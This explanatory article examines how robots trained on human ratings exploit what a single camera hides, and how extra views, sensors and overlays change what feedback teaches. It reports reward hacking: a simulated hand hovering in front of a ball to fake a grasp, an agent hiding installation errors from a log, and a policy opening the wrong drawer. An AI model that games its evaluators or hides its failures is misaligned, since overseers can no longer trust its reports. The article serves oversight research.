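# Extra camera views, sensors and simulator state for human raters whose view is blocked

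## The grasping case and what one camera hides

Some tasks, such as doing a backflip or picking up a ball with a jointed hand, are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a formula. Engineers can train a robot to do them using human judgments. A person, the rater, watches video of the robot and says which behavior is better, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy (the learned rule by which it chooses its actions) toward what raters prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

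If the picture a rater judges doesn't show whether the fingers touch the ball, a policy can get good ratings without touching it. Engineers have tried to fix this by giving raters more information, such as a second camera view or a sensor reading. How much each addition helps depends on what the original picture left out.

### What OpenAI reported in 2017

The best-known case comes from *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's June 13, 2017 post about joint work with DeepMind. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp items learned instead to put its manipulator between the camera and the object. Raters mistook this for a grasp because it looked like one from the camera's position. The researchers then added thick white lines to the raters' video to make depth easier to judge, and wrote that this "addressed this particular problem".

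OpenAI published no figure for how often raters mistook hovering for grasping before or after it added the white lines. It also didn't report any test of whether the policy found another trick once the first was gone. The post's only animation of the case already includes the white lines, so it doesn't show the view that fooled the raters.

Later retellings haven't added measurements. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that fooled the evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object, and credits the animation to the research paper behind the post. That paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), never mentions the grasping task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behavior, blames the single viewpoint and quotes the post.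 The case is therefore good evidence that the failure can happen, but very weak evidence that the white lines cured it.

### From two clips to a policy

The paper does explain the training method in detail, and the details matter for why a fooled rater does lasting damage.

While the policy acts in a simulator, the system occasionally shows the rater two clips of the policy's behavior side by side, each one to two seconds long. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's companion post, shows the rater's screen with its four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, can't tell. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, raters took three to five seconds on an average pair and saw less than 1% of what the agent did. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated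 experience.

No rater could score all 70 hours, so a second learned function stands in for the person. This is the reward model. It assigns a number to each moment of behavior, and the training procedure fits those numbers to the rater's choices. Write R₁ and R₂ for the totals that the reward model gives to two clips. The assumed probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

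If the totals are 2 and 1, the formula gives about 73%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the figure to about 71%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that these probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize the reward model's output, new clips go to the rater, and the cycle repeats. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both the OpenAI post and the paper, described the same three parts (the human, the model of what the human wants, and the learner that maximizes that model) in conversation with Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He added that "you don't want AI systems tricking you".

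Suppose a rater compares a clip of a real grasp with a clip of a hand hovering in front of the ball, and the blocked view makes the two look alike. If the rater realizes that the view is blocked, they can click "can't tell", and the system discards the pair. Otherwise they will click "tie", which the system keeps and records as a half-and-half preference. The formula fits that preference best when R₁ equals R₂, so the tie trains the reward model to score hovering as highly as grasping. If the hovering clip is then compared with a failed attempt in which the hand is visibly off to one side, the rater will probably prefer the hovering, and its score will rise further. Hovering also takes far less skill than closing fingers around a ball, so trial and error is likely to reach it first. None of this requires the policy to represent the rater or intend to deceive.

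More feedback of the same kind doesn't help in the grasping case, unlike in another failure from the same experiments. When people stopped giving feedback early in training on the video game Pong, the agent settled into hitting the ball back and forth forever, because the reward model was guessing about situations that no one had judged. Leike and colleagues present continued feedback as the safeguard, since a person can spot the odd behavior and correct it. But a person can only correct what shows on the screen. When the hand is in front of the ball, each further comparison from the same camera confirms the mistake. The method also favors pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. If raters are consistently wrong, the copies will tend to agree, and such pairs should come up less often.

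The reward model can have information that the rater lacks. In the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the reward model received the agent's inputs and actions, and only the rater saw the video. If the grasping experiment used the same setup (OpenAI doesn't say), the reward model may have received the positions of the hand and ball and still learned to reward hovering, because its labels came from people who had only the video.

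The state is the full set of facts about the scene at a moment, including positions, contacts and forces. The observation is what the rater can see of the state. (Christiano and colleagues use "observation" for the agent's input.) A simulator holds the exact state in memory, and engineers call the facts in it that cameras don't supply privileged state. Most of these facts are unavailable on a physical robot.

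### Depth and occlusion

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat image, and in the simplest model of a camera the rule is short. Put the camera at the origin, looking along the Z axis. A point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z lands on the image at

x = fX / Z,  y = fY / Z,

where f is a constant of the camera, measured in pixels. Double X, Y and Z together and neither x nor y changes. Every point on a straight line out from the camera, a line of sight, lands on the same pixel. The image records the direction of a thing and drops its distance.

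Suppose a camera with f = 800 pixels views a ball 6 cm across, centered 100 cm straight ahead. The ball's edges are 3 cm to either side of its center, so they appear 24 pixels left and right of the middle of the image. A hand that really holds the ball has a finger on each side. If the fingers are 1 cm thick, their outer edges are 4 cm from the center line and appear 800 × 4 / 100 = 32 pixels from the middle of the image.

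If the hand moves 25 cm toward the camera and the fingers close slightly, so that their outer edges are 3 cm from the center line, the edges appear at 800 × 3 / 75, which is again 32 pixels. The fingertips haven't moved on the screen, but the hand is now 25 cm short of the ball.

The match isn't perfect. Each nearer finger looks about 11 pixels wide, compared with 8 for the gripping finger, and its inner edge overlaps the rim of the ball by just under 3 pixels. A rater could catch that with a ruler and a reference image, but one who looks at the pair for a few seconds could easily read the overlap as a firm grip. Motion would be a better clue, because the ball stays put when the hand lifts, but a clip of a second or two may not include a lift.

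Occlusion, when one object hides another from a given viewpoint, removes points from the image entirely, whereas projection removes only the distance of points that do appear. It happens because each pixel shows only the nearest opaque surface along its line of sight. The closer the hand is to the camera, the less of it is needed to hide the ball. At 50 cm from the camera, a part of the hand 3 cm across covers the ball's full width of 48 pixels.

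Adding an exact distance to each pixel would repair one of the two losses but not the other. In the example with the fingers on either side, the reading would be about 75 cm on the fingers and about 97 cm on the front of the ball, so the false grasp would be obvious. With the palm covering the whole ball, every reading in that region would give the distance to the back of the hand, and the rater still couldn't tell whether the far side of the hand touches anything. A second camera off to the side could recover both facts, provided that nothing blocks it too. Even a close-up camera on the robot's own arm, called a *wrist* camera, can be blocked. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on video-based rewards for robots, describes wrist-camera views as "frequently occluded or dominated by the robot end-effector", meaning the gripper.

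One can call the hovering hand and the gripping hand a blind spot, meaning a set of states that differ in value but look the same on the display.

### Missing, misread, or beside the point

Raters can also judge wrongly when nothing blocks their view. Separating the causes is useful because a fix for one can be useless for another.

Sometimes a fact is missing from the image, and the remedy is to add it to the display. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques (the turning forces at the joints) from the standard robotics tasks they used, because torques are "not directly visible to a human supervisor". In their pendulum task, the pole sometimes left the screen, so they told raters to expect many "can't tell" answers. They also gave raters a rule of thumb that a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen is better than one they can't see. That rule happens to discourage moving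 the pendulum off screen, but it works only because the rater notices that the pendulum has gone. In the grasping case, the rater couldn't notice that anything was missing because the image looked like success.

In other cases the image shows the fact, but the judge misreads it. The clearest measurements of this concern a machine judge. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with reward from Robometer, a learned model that scores robot video against a written instruction. Opening the upper drawer instead is a failure, and it is visible in the frames, but Robometer scored it close to a success. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure of any kind about 85% of the time, but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only about 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training on these scores raised the success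 rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate about the same. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials after the Robometer training.

People are presumably better than Robometer at telling one drawer from another, so the numbers don't apply to human raters. But a sharper or additional view of the drawers would not obviously have helped either the model or a person, since the deciding fact was already visible. Luo and colleagues could count these failures only because they read the outcomes from privileged state, which the reward model never received.

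It is unclear whether the 2017 raters lacked information or misread what they had. The image probably contained weak depth cues, such as the apparent thickness of the fingers, and OpenAI described the white lines as an aid to estimating depth, which suggests misreading. But if the hand hid the points of contact, the raters lacked some of the evidence.

A third possibility is that the judge reads a fact correctly, but that fact doesn't settle whether the task succeeded. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent collected the reward by flipping the red block over, without stacking anything. No camera angle would have changed this, because the height was measured correctly but was the wrong criterion for stacking. Similarly, a display could correctly show two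 fingers touching a ball that then slips out as the hand rises. Fixing this requires a better test of success, such as whether the ball goes up with the hand and stays up.

The proposed repairs fall into four families. Extra camera angles are meant to help with both depth and occlusion, and they need no access to the simulator. In *Investigating Reward Hacking When Using Vision-Language Models as Reward Models (VLM-RMs)*, a Stanford student project, Fronsdal, Sun and Quake found that randomized camera angles stopped a policy from exploiting perspective, but they warn that the fix isn't general. Their judge was a vision-language model, which takes images and text and can answer whether a task succeeded. Depth and contact sensors measure distance or touch directly and can work on a physical robot. Overlays are lines, shadows, colors or numbers drawn on the rater's video to show part of the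 state. They usually depend on privileged state, and OpenAI's white lines are the best-known example. Automated success checks are programs or learned classifiers that decide whether the robot did the task, and they either supplement the human judgment or overrule it. They can also be wrong, and false positives are the more harmful error because training then rewards failures that the check accepted as successes.

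## How an added observation changes what feedback teaches

Extra cameras, sensors and overlays change what the rater sees without changing the task. Their effect on the policy depends on what the rater infers from that view. The formula for fitting a reward model leaves out this inference, because it treats the rater's choice as a judgment of the behavior itself. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) accounts for that inference. Its main examples concern software agents, but the mathematics covers any agent whose rater sees only part of the state, and the paper cites the 2017 robot hand as an earlier instance of the problem.

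### From a picture to a belief to a rating

A clip is a sequence of states. Its true return, G, is the total reward the rater would give those states if everything were visible (later rewards may count for less). The rater sees only a sequence of observations and forms a belief about which states produced them.

Lang and colleagues put a rater's beliefs about what happened in a matrix, B. Each row stands for one thing the screen can show, and each column for one possible state sequence. The entries in a row are the probabilities the rater gives those sequences after seeing what the screen shows, so they add up to 1. A rater who sees a hand apparently closed around a ball might put 0.9 in the column for a real grasp and 0.1 in the column for hovering.

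Multiplying B by G gives the believed return of each picture, which is the average of the true returns weighted by the picture's row of B. If a grasp has a return of 1 and hovering has a return of 0, the picture's believed return is 0.9 for this rater, whichever really happened. The rater then chooses between two clips by the same formula as before, with believed returns in place of the reward model's totals and a multiplier that sets how reliably the rater picks the better-looking clip.

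Each state sequence has a true return, G, and an apparent return, G_obs, which is the return raters believe it has given what they see. Averaging each over the state sequences a policy π produces gives the policy's true score, J(π), and its apparent score, J_obs(π). Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons recovers G_obs up to an added constant, and therefore favors the policy with the highest J_obs. Giving the reward model the full state doesn't change this, because the labels are still based only on believed returns.

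### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A clip's overestimation error, E⁺, is G_obs − G when that difference is positive and zero otherwise. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is G − G_obs when that difference is positive and zero otherwise. With the beliefs above, the rater overestimates a hovering clip by 0.9 and underestimates a real grasp by 0.1.

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which is normally the optimal one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value J than the reference. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the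 next step.

Both failures appear in their example of an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with error messages on, or try with them off so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or tried CUDA and hidden the failure. With a penalty of 1 for hiding a failure, the returns are 11 for success, 1 for stopping, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

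Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. The rater then believes the short log has a return of −2. Hiding errors has a true average return of 3, but the rater's estimates average 4.5. The open attempt has an average return of 3.5, which the rater estimates correctly. Training therefore favors hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. If the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 5/6, training would favor the open attempt.

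But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure rates stopping at −4.4. The open attempt, truly worth −2.5, now looks better, so the agent engages in overjustification by making an attempt that is very likely to fail but shows it isn't hiding a failure.

Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that each state always produces the same picture. It shows that if no truly best policy gets or ties for the top rating, a top-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best one. For every clip, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, E⁺ − E⁻, equals G_obs − G, so for every policy the difference between the average errors equals J_obs − J. The top-rated policy has a higher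 J_obs and a lower J than the best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a larger average overestimation error, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimation error, which is overjustification, or both.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J. The top-rated policy's evaluation error exceeds the best policy's by at least the true value that training loses by choosing the top-rated one. It follows that if a display kept the evaluation error between −ε and ε for every policy, training could lose at most 2ε. Meeting that condition for every policy is demanding, because a rater can be right on average about the clips seen so far and still misjudge one rare fake by nearly the full value of the task.

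The assumption of deterministic observations matters for some of the repairs. A simulated camera satisfies it, but a touch sensor whose readings vary at random does not. For such a sensor, the argument that ordinary training recovers G_obs no longer holds, and the theorem leaves open whether adding the sensor causes problems.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

So far the learning system has taken the rater's choices at face value. Suppose instead that it is given B exactly and has unlimited comparisons. It can then compute the believed return of every picture, up to a constant, and try to infer G from these values.

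Theorem 5.2 describes how far it can get. A candidate return function G̃ fits all the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,  with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

The constant c is harmless because adding the same amount to every clip doesn't change which policy is best. Γ (gamma) adds up the rewards of single states into the return of a sequence, and its image, im Γ, is the set of return functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce. The kernel of B, ker B, is the set of functions that average to zero under every row of B. G′ must be in both sets, and Lang and colleagues call this overlap (∩) the ambiguity. Adding any member of the ambiguity to G leaves every choice probability unchanged, so more comparisons can't rule it out. Unlike Theorem 4.5, this result doesn't need deterministic observations.

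If observations are deterministic and the rater updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, each observation that k different sequences could have produced adds k − 1 dimensions to ker B. When the behavior consists of a single step, im Γ contains every possible return function, so the ambiguity is all of ker B.

In longer tasks, im Γ can remove some or all of the ambiguity. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs Python and then the NumPy library, and a silent, successful NumPy install leaves the same log as skipping NumPy. The ambiguity is still zero, because other, unambiguous logs determine the value of the run that skips NumPy. The only unknown left in the rating of the ambiguous log is the value of the run with the silent install.

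An unreliable sensor can help a learning system distinguish states that a perfectly sharp camera behind the hand cannot, provided that the system knows how unreliable the rater thinks the sensor is. Lang and colleagues work through a case with two states, worth −1 and 2, and an observation that identifies the state correctly two times in three, as a cheap contact sensor might. The rater's beliefs are (2/3, 1/3) after one reading and (1/3, 2/3) after the other, so the believed returns are 0 and 1. A system that knows these beliefs can solve the two equations and recover the true gap of 3 from the believed gap of 1.

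### Why a new sensor can't add ambiguity, if the rater is coherent

The effect of a new sensor on the ambiguity follows from these definitions. The derivation below is not one of Lang and colleagues' theorems.

Keep the old picture on the screen and put the new reading beside it. One old picture o now splits into several, o₁, o₂ and so on, one for each reading that can accompany it. A coherent rater's belief before looking at the reading is the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible reading, weighted by how likely they think each reading is:

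old row for o = w₁ × (new row for o₁) + w₂ × (new row for o₂) + …

The weights w₁, w₂, … add up to 1. If a function G′ averages to zero under every new row, its average under the old row is w₁ × 0 + w₂ × 0 + … = 0, so everything in the new kernel was already in the old one. Γ depends on the task and not on the screen, so im Γ doesn't change. The ambiguity can therefore shrink but not grow. It stays the same if the readings never change the rater's belief, as when the same hand also blocks the second camera.

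*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard test for whether one signal is at least as informative as another. The first signal passes if someone who has it could generate the second from it, possibly using random numbers, without knowing the state. Adding a panel to a rater's view passes the test because the rater can always cover the panel. Replacing the front camera with a side camera usually fails, and the ambiguity may then move to different states instead of shrinking.

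The test covers only the signal, but the derivation also requires a rater who uses that signal coherently. If a crowded screen leaves people unsure of something the old picture showed clearly, the old rows are no longer averages of the new ones, and the ambiguity can grow. Emmons and colleagues describe a related case in which a person makes more mistakes when given complete information, so an assistant that fully shares the person's goals may do better to withhold some of it.

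More importantly, less ambiguity doesn't guarantee a better policy. The ambiguity measures what a learning system could infer if it were given B, but ordinary training maximizes the rating without using B.

### One camera, then two: an illustration

A small example shows how the two can come apart. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. A hand can bring about four outcomes:

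- H: it really holds the ball (worth 1).
- F1: it hovers short of the ball, which is obvious from the side (worth 0).
- F2: its fingers surround the ball but stop a millimeter short of touching it, which looks like a grasp from both cameras (worth 0).
- P: it rolls the ball partway to the target in plain view, a visible partial success (worth 0.6).

With one camera, H, F1 and F2 all produce the same picture, "looks held". A trusting rater who sees it assigns probability 0.90 to H, 0.09 to F1 and 0.01 to F2. A wary rater assigns them 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Only H is worth anything, so the trusting rater rates the picture at 0.90 and the wary one at 0.50. Both rate P at 0.6.

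With the side camera added, F1 produces a distinct picture and is rated 0. "Looks held" now means that the grasp looks right from both sides. Only H and F2 can produce that result, so each rater divides their belief between those two in the same proportions as before. The trusting rater's rating becomes 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the wary rater's becomes 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 0.91.

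| Rater and display | H | F1 | F2 | P | Top-rated | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting, one camera | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | H, F1 or F2 | 1 or 0 |
| Trusting, two cameras | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.60 | H or F2 | 1 or 0 |
| Wary, one camera | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | P | 0.6 |
| Wary, two cameras | 0.91 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.60 | H or F2 | 1 or 0 |

The second camera removes F1 for both raters. With the trusting rater, this can improve the result but can't make it worse. Before, the policy could get the top rating with either fake, and F1 is probably the easiest of the three behaviors to learn. Afterward, only a real grasp (H) or the harder fake (F2) gets the top rating. If F2 is still easier to learn than H, the result is as worthless as before.

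For the wary rater, adding a second camera can make the true result worse. With one camera, training settles on P, and the true result is 0.6. This is overjustification, since the policy passes up a real grasp that the rater wouldn't have believed in. With two cameras, "looks held" rates higher than P, so training favors behavior that looks held. The true result then rises to 1 if H is easier to learn than F2, but falls to 0 if F2 is easier.

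This happens because the better display makes the remaining fake, F2, more credible. Nearly all of the wary rater's doubt was about F1, and the side view removes that doubt by ruling F1 out. With two cameras, P stays on top only if the rater thinks F2 is at least two-thirds as likely as a real grasp, and this rater thinks it is one-tenth as likely. A rater's suspicion helps only if it is about something the display still doesn't show.

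In the table, H and F2 tie, so the outcome depends on which one training reaches first. If real grasps sometimes fail, the fake earns more. Suppose one in five attempts at a real grasp ends in a visible drop, rated 0, while F2 always succeeds. With the wary rater and two cameras, attempting the grasp then earns an average rating of 0.73, and F2 earns 0.91. Once training has found F2, it favors F2 however easy the grasp is to learn, and the case meets the definition of deceptive inflation exactly.

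As Emmons and colleagues note, a classic theorem holds that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker. The wary rater would benefit from a second camera if the mix of outcomes stayed fixed. For example, the rater might choose, for each "looks held" clip, between its actual outcome and a guaranteed 0.6. With one camera, the best choice is always the 0.6. With two, the rater keeps the 55% of clips that pass, which yields 0.50, and takes 0.6 in place of the 45% that turn out to be F1, which yields 0.27, for a total of 0.77.

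The mix changes during training. The rater's odds of ten to one in favor of H might describe the clips from early training quite well, but a policy that has learned F2 produces nothing else. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, because J_obs then equals J. A rater who knew that the policy had learned F2 would rate the picture at 0. Real raters don't usually know this, so they need the video.

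### If the learning system knows what the rater believes

The derivation holds in this example. With one camera, three outcomes share a picture, so the feedback leaves two numbers undetermined. A second camera reduces that to one. For example, the trusting rater's feedback from one camera would be the same if a real grasp were worth 0 and F1 were worth 10, because 0.09 × 10 is also 0.90. The second camera rules this out because the rater now scores F1 separately. But the feedback would also be the same if a real grasp were worth 0 and F2 were worth 90, and the second camera doesn't rule that out. Even a learning system that knew B perfectly would need some other basis for choosing the true values.

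Lang and colleagues tested the idea on their two installation examples, with two settings of each. Their raters were simulated, and the reward model learned from exact choice probabilities instead of sampled answers. Ordinary training found the optimal policy in none of the four settings, while training that accounted for the rater's partial view found it in three. In the fourth, the CUDA example with even odds, ambiguity remained, so the policy kept hiding errors and the rater kept overestimating it by 1.5. The theory also predicted remaining ambiguity in one of the three successes, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. The clearest support therefore comes from the two NumPy settings, which have no ambiguity. The experiment was a proof of concept on tiny problems and involved no robots.

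Knowing B can also lead to a worse choice. In another example from Lang and colleagues, two options look alike and are equally poor, while a third is better and plainly visible. Ordinary training picks the third. A system that reasons from B may settle on a return function that fits all the feedback but ranks one of the two look-alikes highest. Lang and colleagues leave open how a system should choose among the return functions that fit, and how cautiously it should act while it can't choose.

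The main limit is that someone has to supply B. Beliefs differ between raters, and as Lang and colleagues concede, nobody looking at a complex scene holds probabilities over complete sequences of states. They prove that when the ambiguity is zero, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but how small depends on the sensor. If the two-state contact sensor described earlier is right only 51% of the time, the true gap is 50 times the believed gap. A system that assumes 52% will multiply the believed gap by 25 and infer half the true gap. A sensor that barely changes the rater's belief may therefore remove the ambiguity in theory and still be of little use.

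Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the requirement more realistic by replacing beliefs about whole state sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. If the system correctly models the rater as mistaking a hovering hand for a grasp, it can attribute the good rating to grasping rather than hovering. They also show that the assumed belief model needn't be exact, as long as it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large pretrained networks, but the work is theoretical and they call the proposal preliminary.

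Li and colleagues object that this approach depends on belief states specified by hand, which won't carry over to open-ended tasks. For language-model agents, they propose instead a monitor that reads the full record of what the agent did. Their objection seems weaker for a single grasp, where only a few facts matter (contact, distance, and whether the ball comes up with the hand). But even there, someone would have to find out how much weight raters give to fakes they have never seen. A rater who has never thought of F2 gives it no weight, so its entry in the row is zero, and no amount of feedback on that picture carries information about what F2 is worth.

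## Extra camera angles for human raters

The 2017 robot hand fooled people who saw it from one camera position, so the obvious fix is to film it from a second position too. The geometric argument for this is sound, but it is less clear how much a second view helps people judge clips. The evidence comes from the related tasks of predicting from pictures whether a grasp will hold, counting mistakes in surgical training videos, and operating robot arms by remote control.

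### Where two lines of sight cross

Take the earlier front camera again, with f = 800 pixels and a ball 100 cm away. A finger that really gripped the ball and a finger hovering 25 cm short of it both had their outer edge 32 pixels from the middle of the image. Now place an identical camera 100 cm to the right of the ball and aim it at the ball, at a right angle to the first. Distance from the front camera, which the first image loses, runs from side to side in the second. A point at sideways position X and distance Z (in centimeters, measured from the front camera as before) appears in the side image at the horizontal position

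u = 800 × (Z − 100) / (100 − X).

The denominator is the point's distance from the side camera. The ball's center appears at u = 0, as does the outer edge of the gripping finger (X = 4, Z = 100). The hovering finger (X = 3, Z = 75) appears at about u = −206. The ball's edge is only 24 pixels from its center, so the image shows a wide gap between the ball and the hovering finger.

Together the two images fix the finger's position. Each image gives the equation of a line of sight, which for the front image is X = 0.04 × Z. For the hovering finger, the two lines cross only at X = 3, Z = 75. The rater doesn't need to solve these equations, because the gap is visible in the side image. The side image also shows the hand between the front camera and the ball, so the rater can see why the front image may be misleading. With only the front camera, the rater had no reason to click "can't tell".

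The angle between the cameras matters a lot. Suppose the hand stops 1 cm short of the ball. A second camera at a right angle to the first shows that gap as 8 pixels. A second camera 10 degrees from the first, at the same distance from the ball, shows it as about 1.4 pixels, because most of the gap still runs along its line of sight. Two cameras mounted side by side are therefore a poor choice for a rater who looks at the pictures separately.

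The two lines of sight must also lead to the same point. On a hand with several fingers, one finger can seem to touch the ball in the front view and another in the side view, when neither does. To catch this, the rater has to match the fingers across the two pictures, probably within a few seconds.

The side camera's view can also be blocked. If the fingers close on the ball from the left and right, a camera on the right faces the back of one finger, which hides where that finger meets the ball. A camera can show a gap between finger and ball only if it has a line of sight through it. The front camera does, as long as the palm isn't in the way, but a 1 mm gap at 100 cm is only 0.8 pixels wide. So in the earlier four-outcome example, a rater with both views could still miss that the fingers stopped a millimeter short. From 20 cm away, the same gap would be 4 pixels wide, which a careful rater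 might see.

### Where to put the second camera

An overhead camera avoids the side camera's problem. If the fingers close from the left and right, a view from above can show both how far the hand is from the ball and whether there is space between finger and ball. But it shows height poorly. From 100 cm above, the 6 cm ball is 48 pixels wide, and lifting it 5 cm increases that to about 50.5 pixels, a difference few people would notice. The best evidence of a grasp is that the ball leaves the table, which is hard to see from above. A low side camera shows it directly, as a strip of background under the ball. Many robot arms also reach down from above and block the overhead view.

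A rater can need another camera angle because something blocks the view, or because an unblocked camera is in the wrong place for the question they have to answer. *Remote Telemanipulation with Adapting Viewpoints in Visually Complex Environments* (Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher, 2019) describes both cases. A trained coder watched head-camera videos of people working in their own kitchens and noted when they changed their viewpoint. People looked down into a drawer to pick out a fork and leaned around a cereal box to reach a mug. They also looked at a toaster from above to see the slots, although nothing blocked their view of its sides.

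A wrist camera supplies the close-up that a distant camera lacks. It also helps raters judge a lift, because a firmly held ball stays in the same place in the picture while the background moves. But as Rakita and colleagues point out, such a camera ties the viewpoint to the point of manipulation, so neither can change without the other. The gripper also often fills the picture, a problem *SOLE-R1* noted too. When the video is used to compute a reward, the policy can affect what the wrist camera shows by moving the wrist, whereas it can't change the viewpoint of a fixed side camera.

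The remaining option is to let the rater move the camera. In a simulator this is easy in principle, because software can save the states of a clip and redraw them from any angle the rater asks for. On a physical robot, raters can only choose among the angles that real cameras recorded. Rakita and colleagues built a version for remote operators in which a second robot arm holds the camera. When the gripper disappears from view, the camera arm moves toward the direction from which the working arm approached, because the working arm has just passed through that space and nothing solid can be there. It stops before lining up exactly with the gripper, because the gripper would then block the view of its own work. The operator can also nudge the camera or look around the room.

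Their rule keeps the gripper in sight, but a rater needs to see the contact between the gripper and the object, which is harder. A camera that the rater steers also helps only if the rater moves it. The hovering hand looked like a success from the front, so a rater in a hurry would have had no particular reason to check another angle. Showing a fixed second view by default therefore seems safer, although raters who do look from many angles would prevent a policy from tuning its behavior to a single known one.

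When a hand wraps around a small object, every outside camera shows the backs of the fingers, wherever it is placed, so raters can't tell whether the object is loose or even missing. Extra cameras also don't lengthen the clip. If the object slips out half a second after a two-second clip ends, raters won't see it from any angle. Longer clips that include a lift and a pause would help with both problems, but they also take raters more time.

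### What people notice when they have two views

The closest human evidence on grasping comes from *Visual cues used to evaluate grasps from images* (Sundberg, Litwinczyk and colleagues, 2016). Participants saw two pictures of each robot grasp, one from the front and one from the side, and rated from 1 to 5 how well they expected the grasp to work. The researchers already knew which grasps worked, and they tracked the participants' eye movements.

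Most wrong predictions were false positives, in which people expected a bad grasp to work. This bias was worse for grasps that people ranked as human-like. So people were still overconfident with a second picture, even though the two views were separated by the angle recommended on geometric grounds.

The strength of this evidence depends on the mix of grasps, because a share of errors isn't an error rate. If 70% of the grasps shown were bad and people misjudged good and bad ones equally often, 70% of their errors would be false positives without any bias toward optimism. The result for human-like grasps is harder to explain that way, unless those grasps happened to fail more often. It is also more worrying for training, because raters who favor grips that look human will push a policy toward the kind of grip they are most likely to mistake for a good one.

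The eye tracking suggests a reason. Earlier studies found that people grasping things themselves look at several places, including the object's center line, its top and the points of contact. Sundberg and colleagues found that participants looked at the center line and the top, but looked at the robot's fingers, wrist and arm instead of the contact points. They used the first picture mainly to establish the object's position and shape, and the second mainly to check the positions of the fingers and wrist. Gaze is an imperfect guide to what someone takes in, and a person can learn something about contact by looking at a finger. But participants seem to have judged the hand's pose, and the fake grasp that stops a millimeter short also has a good pose.

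Participants in the experiment predicted an outcome from still pictures, whereas a rater watching video can often see whether the object comes up. All participants saw both views, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse they would have done with only one.

Allani (2016), in *Analyzing Human Gaze Patterns During Grasping Tasks To Advance Robotic Grasping*, found a similar habit in people operating a robot hand, who spent much more time looking at it than at their own hand in the same tasks, particularly at the wrist and finger positions. In a follow-up study, people judged grasps from images more effectively when the camera angles clearly showed the features they wanted to look at. This is some evidence that camera angle matters and should be chosen with raters' habits in mind. It doesn't show what to do when raters want to look at the wrist but need to see the fingertip to judge the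 grasp.

Surgical training offers a more direct test of a second view, because assessors score a trainee's skill with a surgical robot by watching recordings after the task is over. In one experiment, participants watched recordings of a training task, some from one camera inside the body and some from two, and counted the errors in each. Every participant saw both kinds of recording, so differences between people couldn't explain the result. The second view improved accuracy by approximately 9%. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is a relative change or percentage points, but a relative change seems more likely because participants were counting errors, not answering yes or no. *Orientation Matters* (Abdelaal, Hong and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same group, describes the improvement as "modest", which is fair on either reading.

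The follow-up showed one view at a time and varied how the camera moved. In the simulated task, a robot moves a ring along a bent rail and makes an error whenever the ring touches the rail. Thirty people with little or no experience of surgery counted the touches in video, and the researchers dropped three who failed an attention check. One camera stayed fixed and showed the whole task. A second kept the ring in the middle of the picture. A third also turned to face the ring squarely, so the viewer could look through the hole and see the space between ring and rail.

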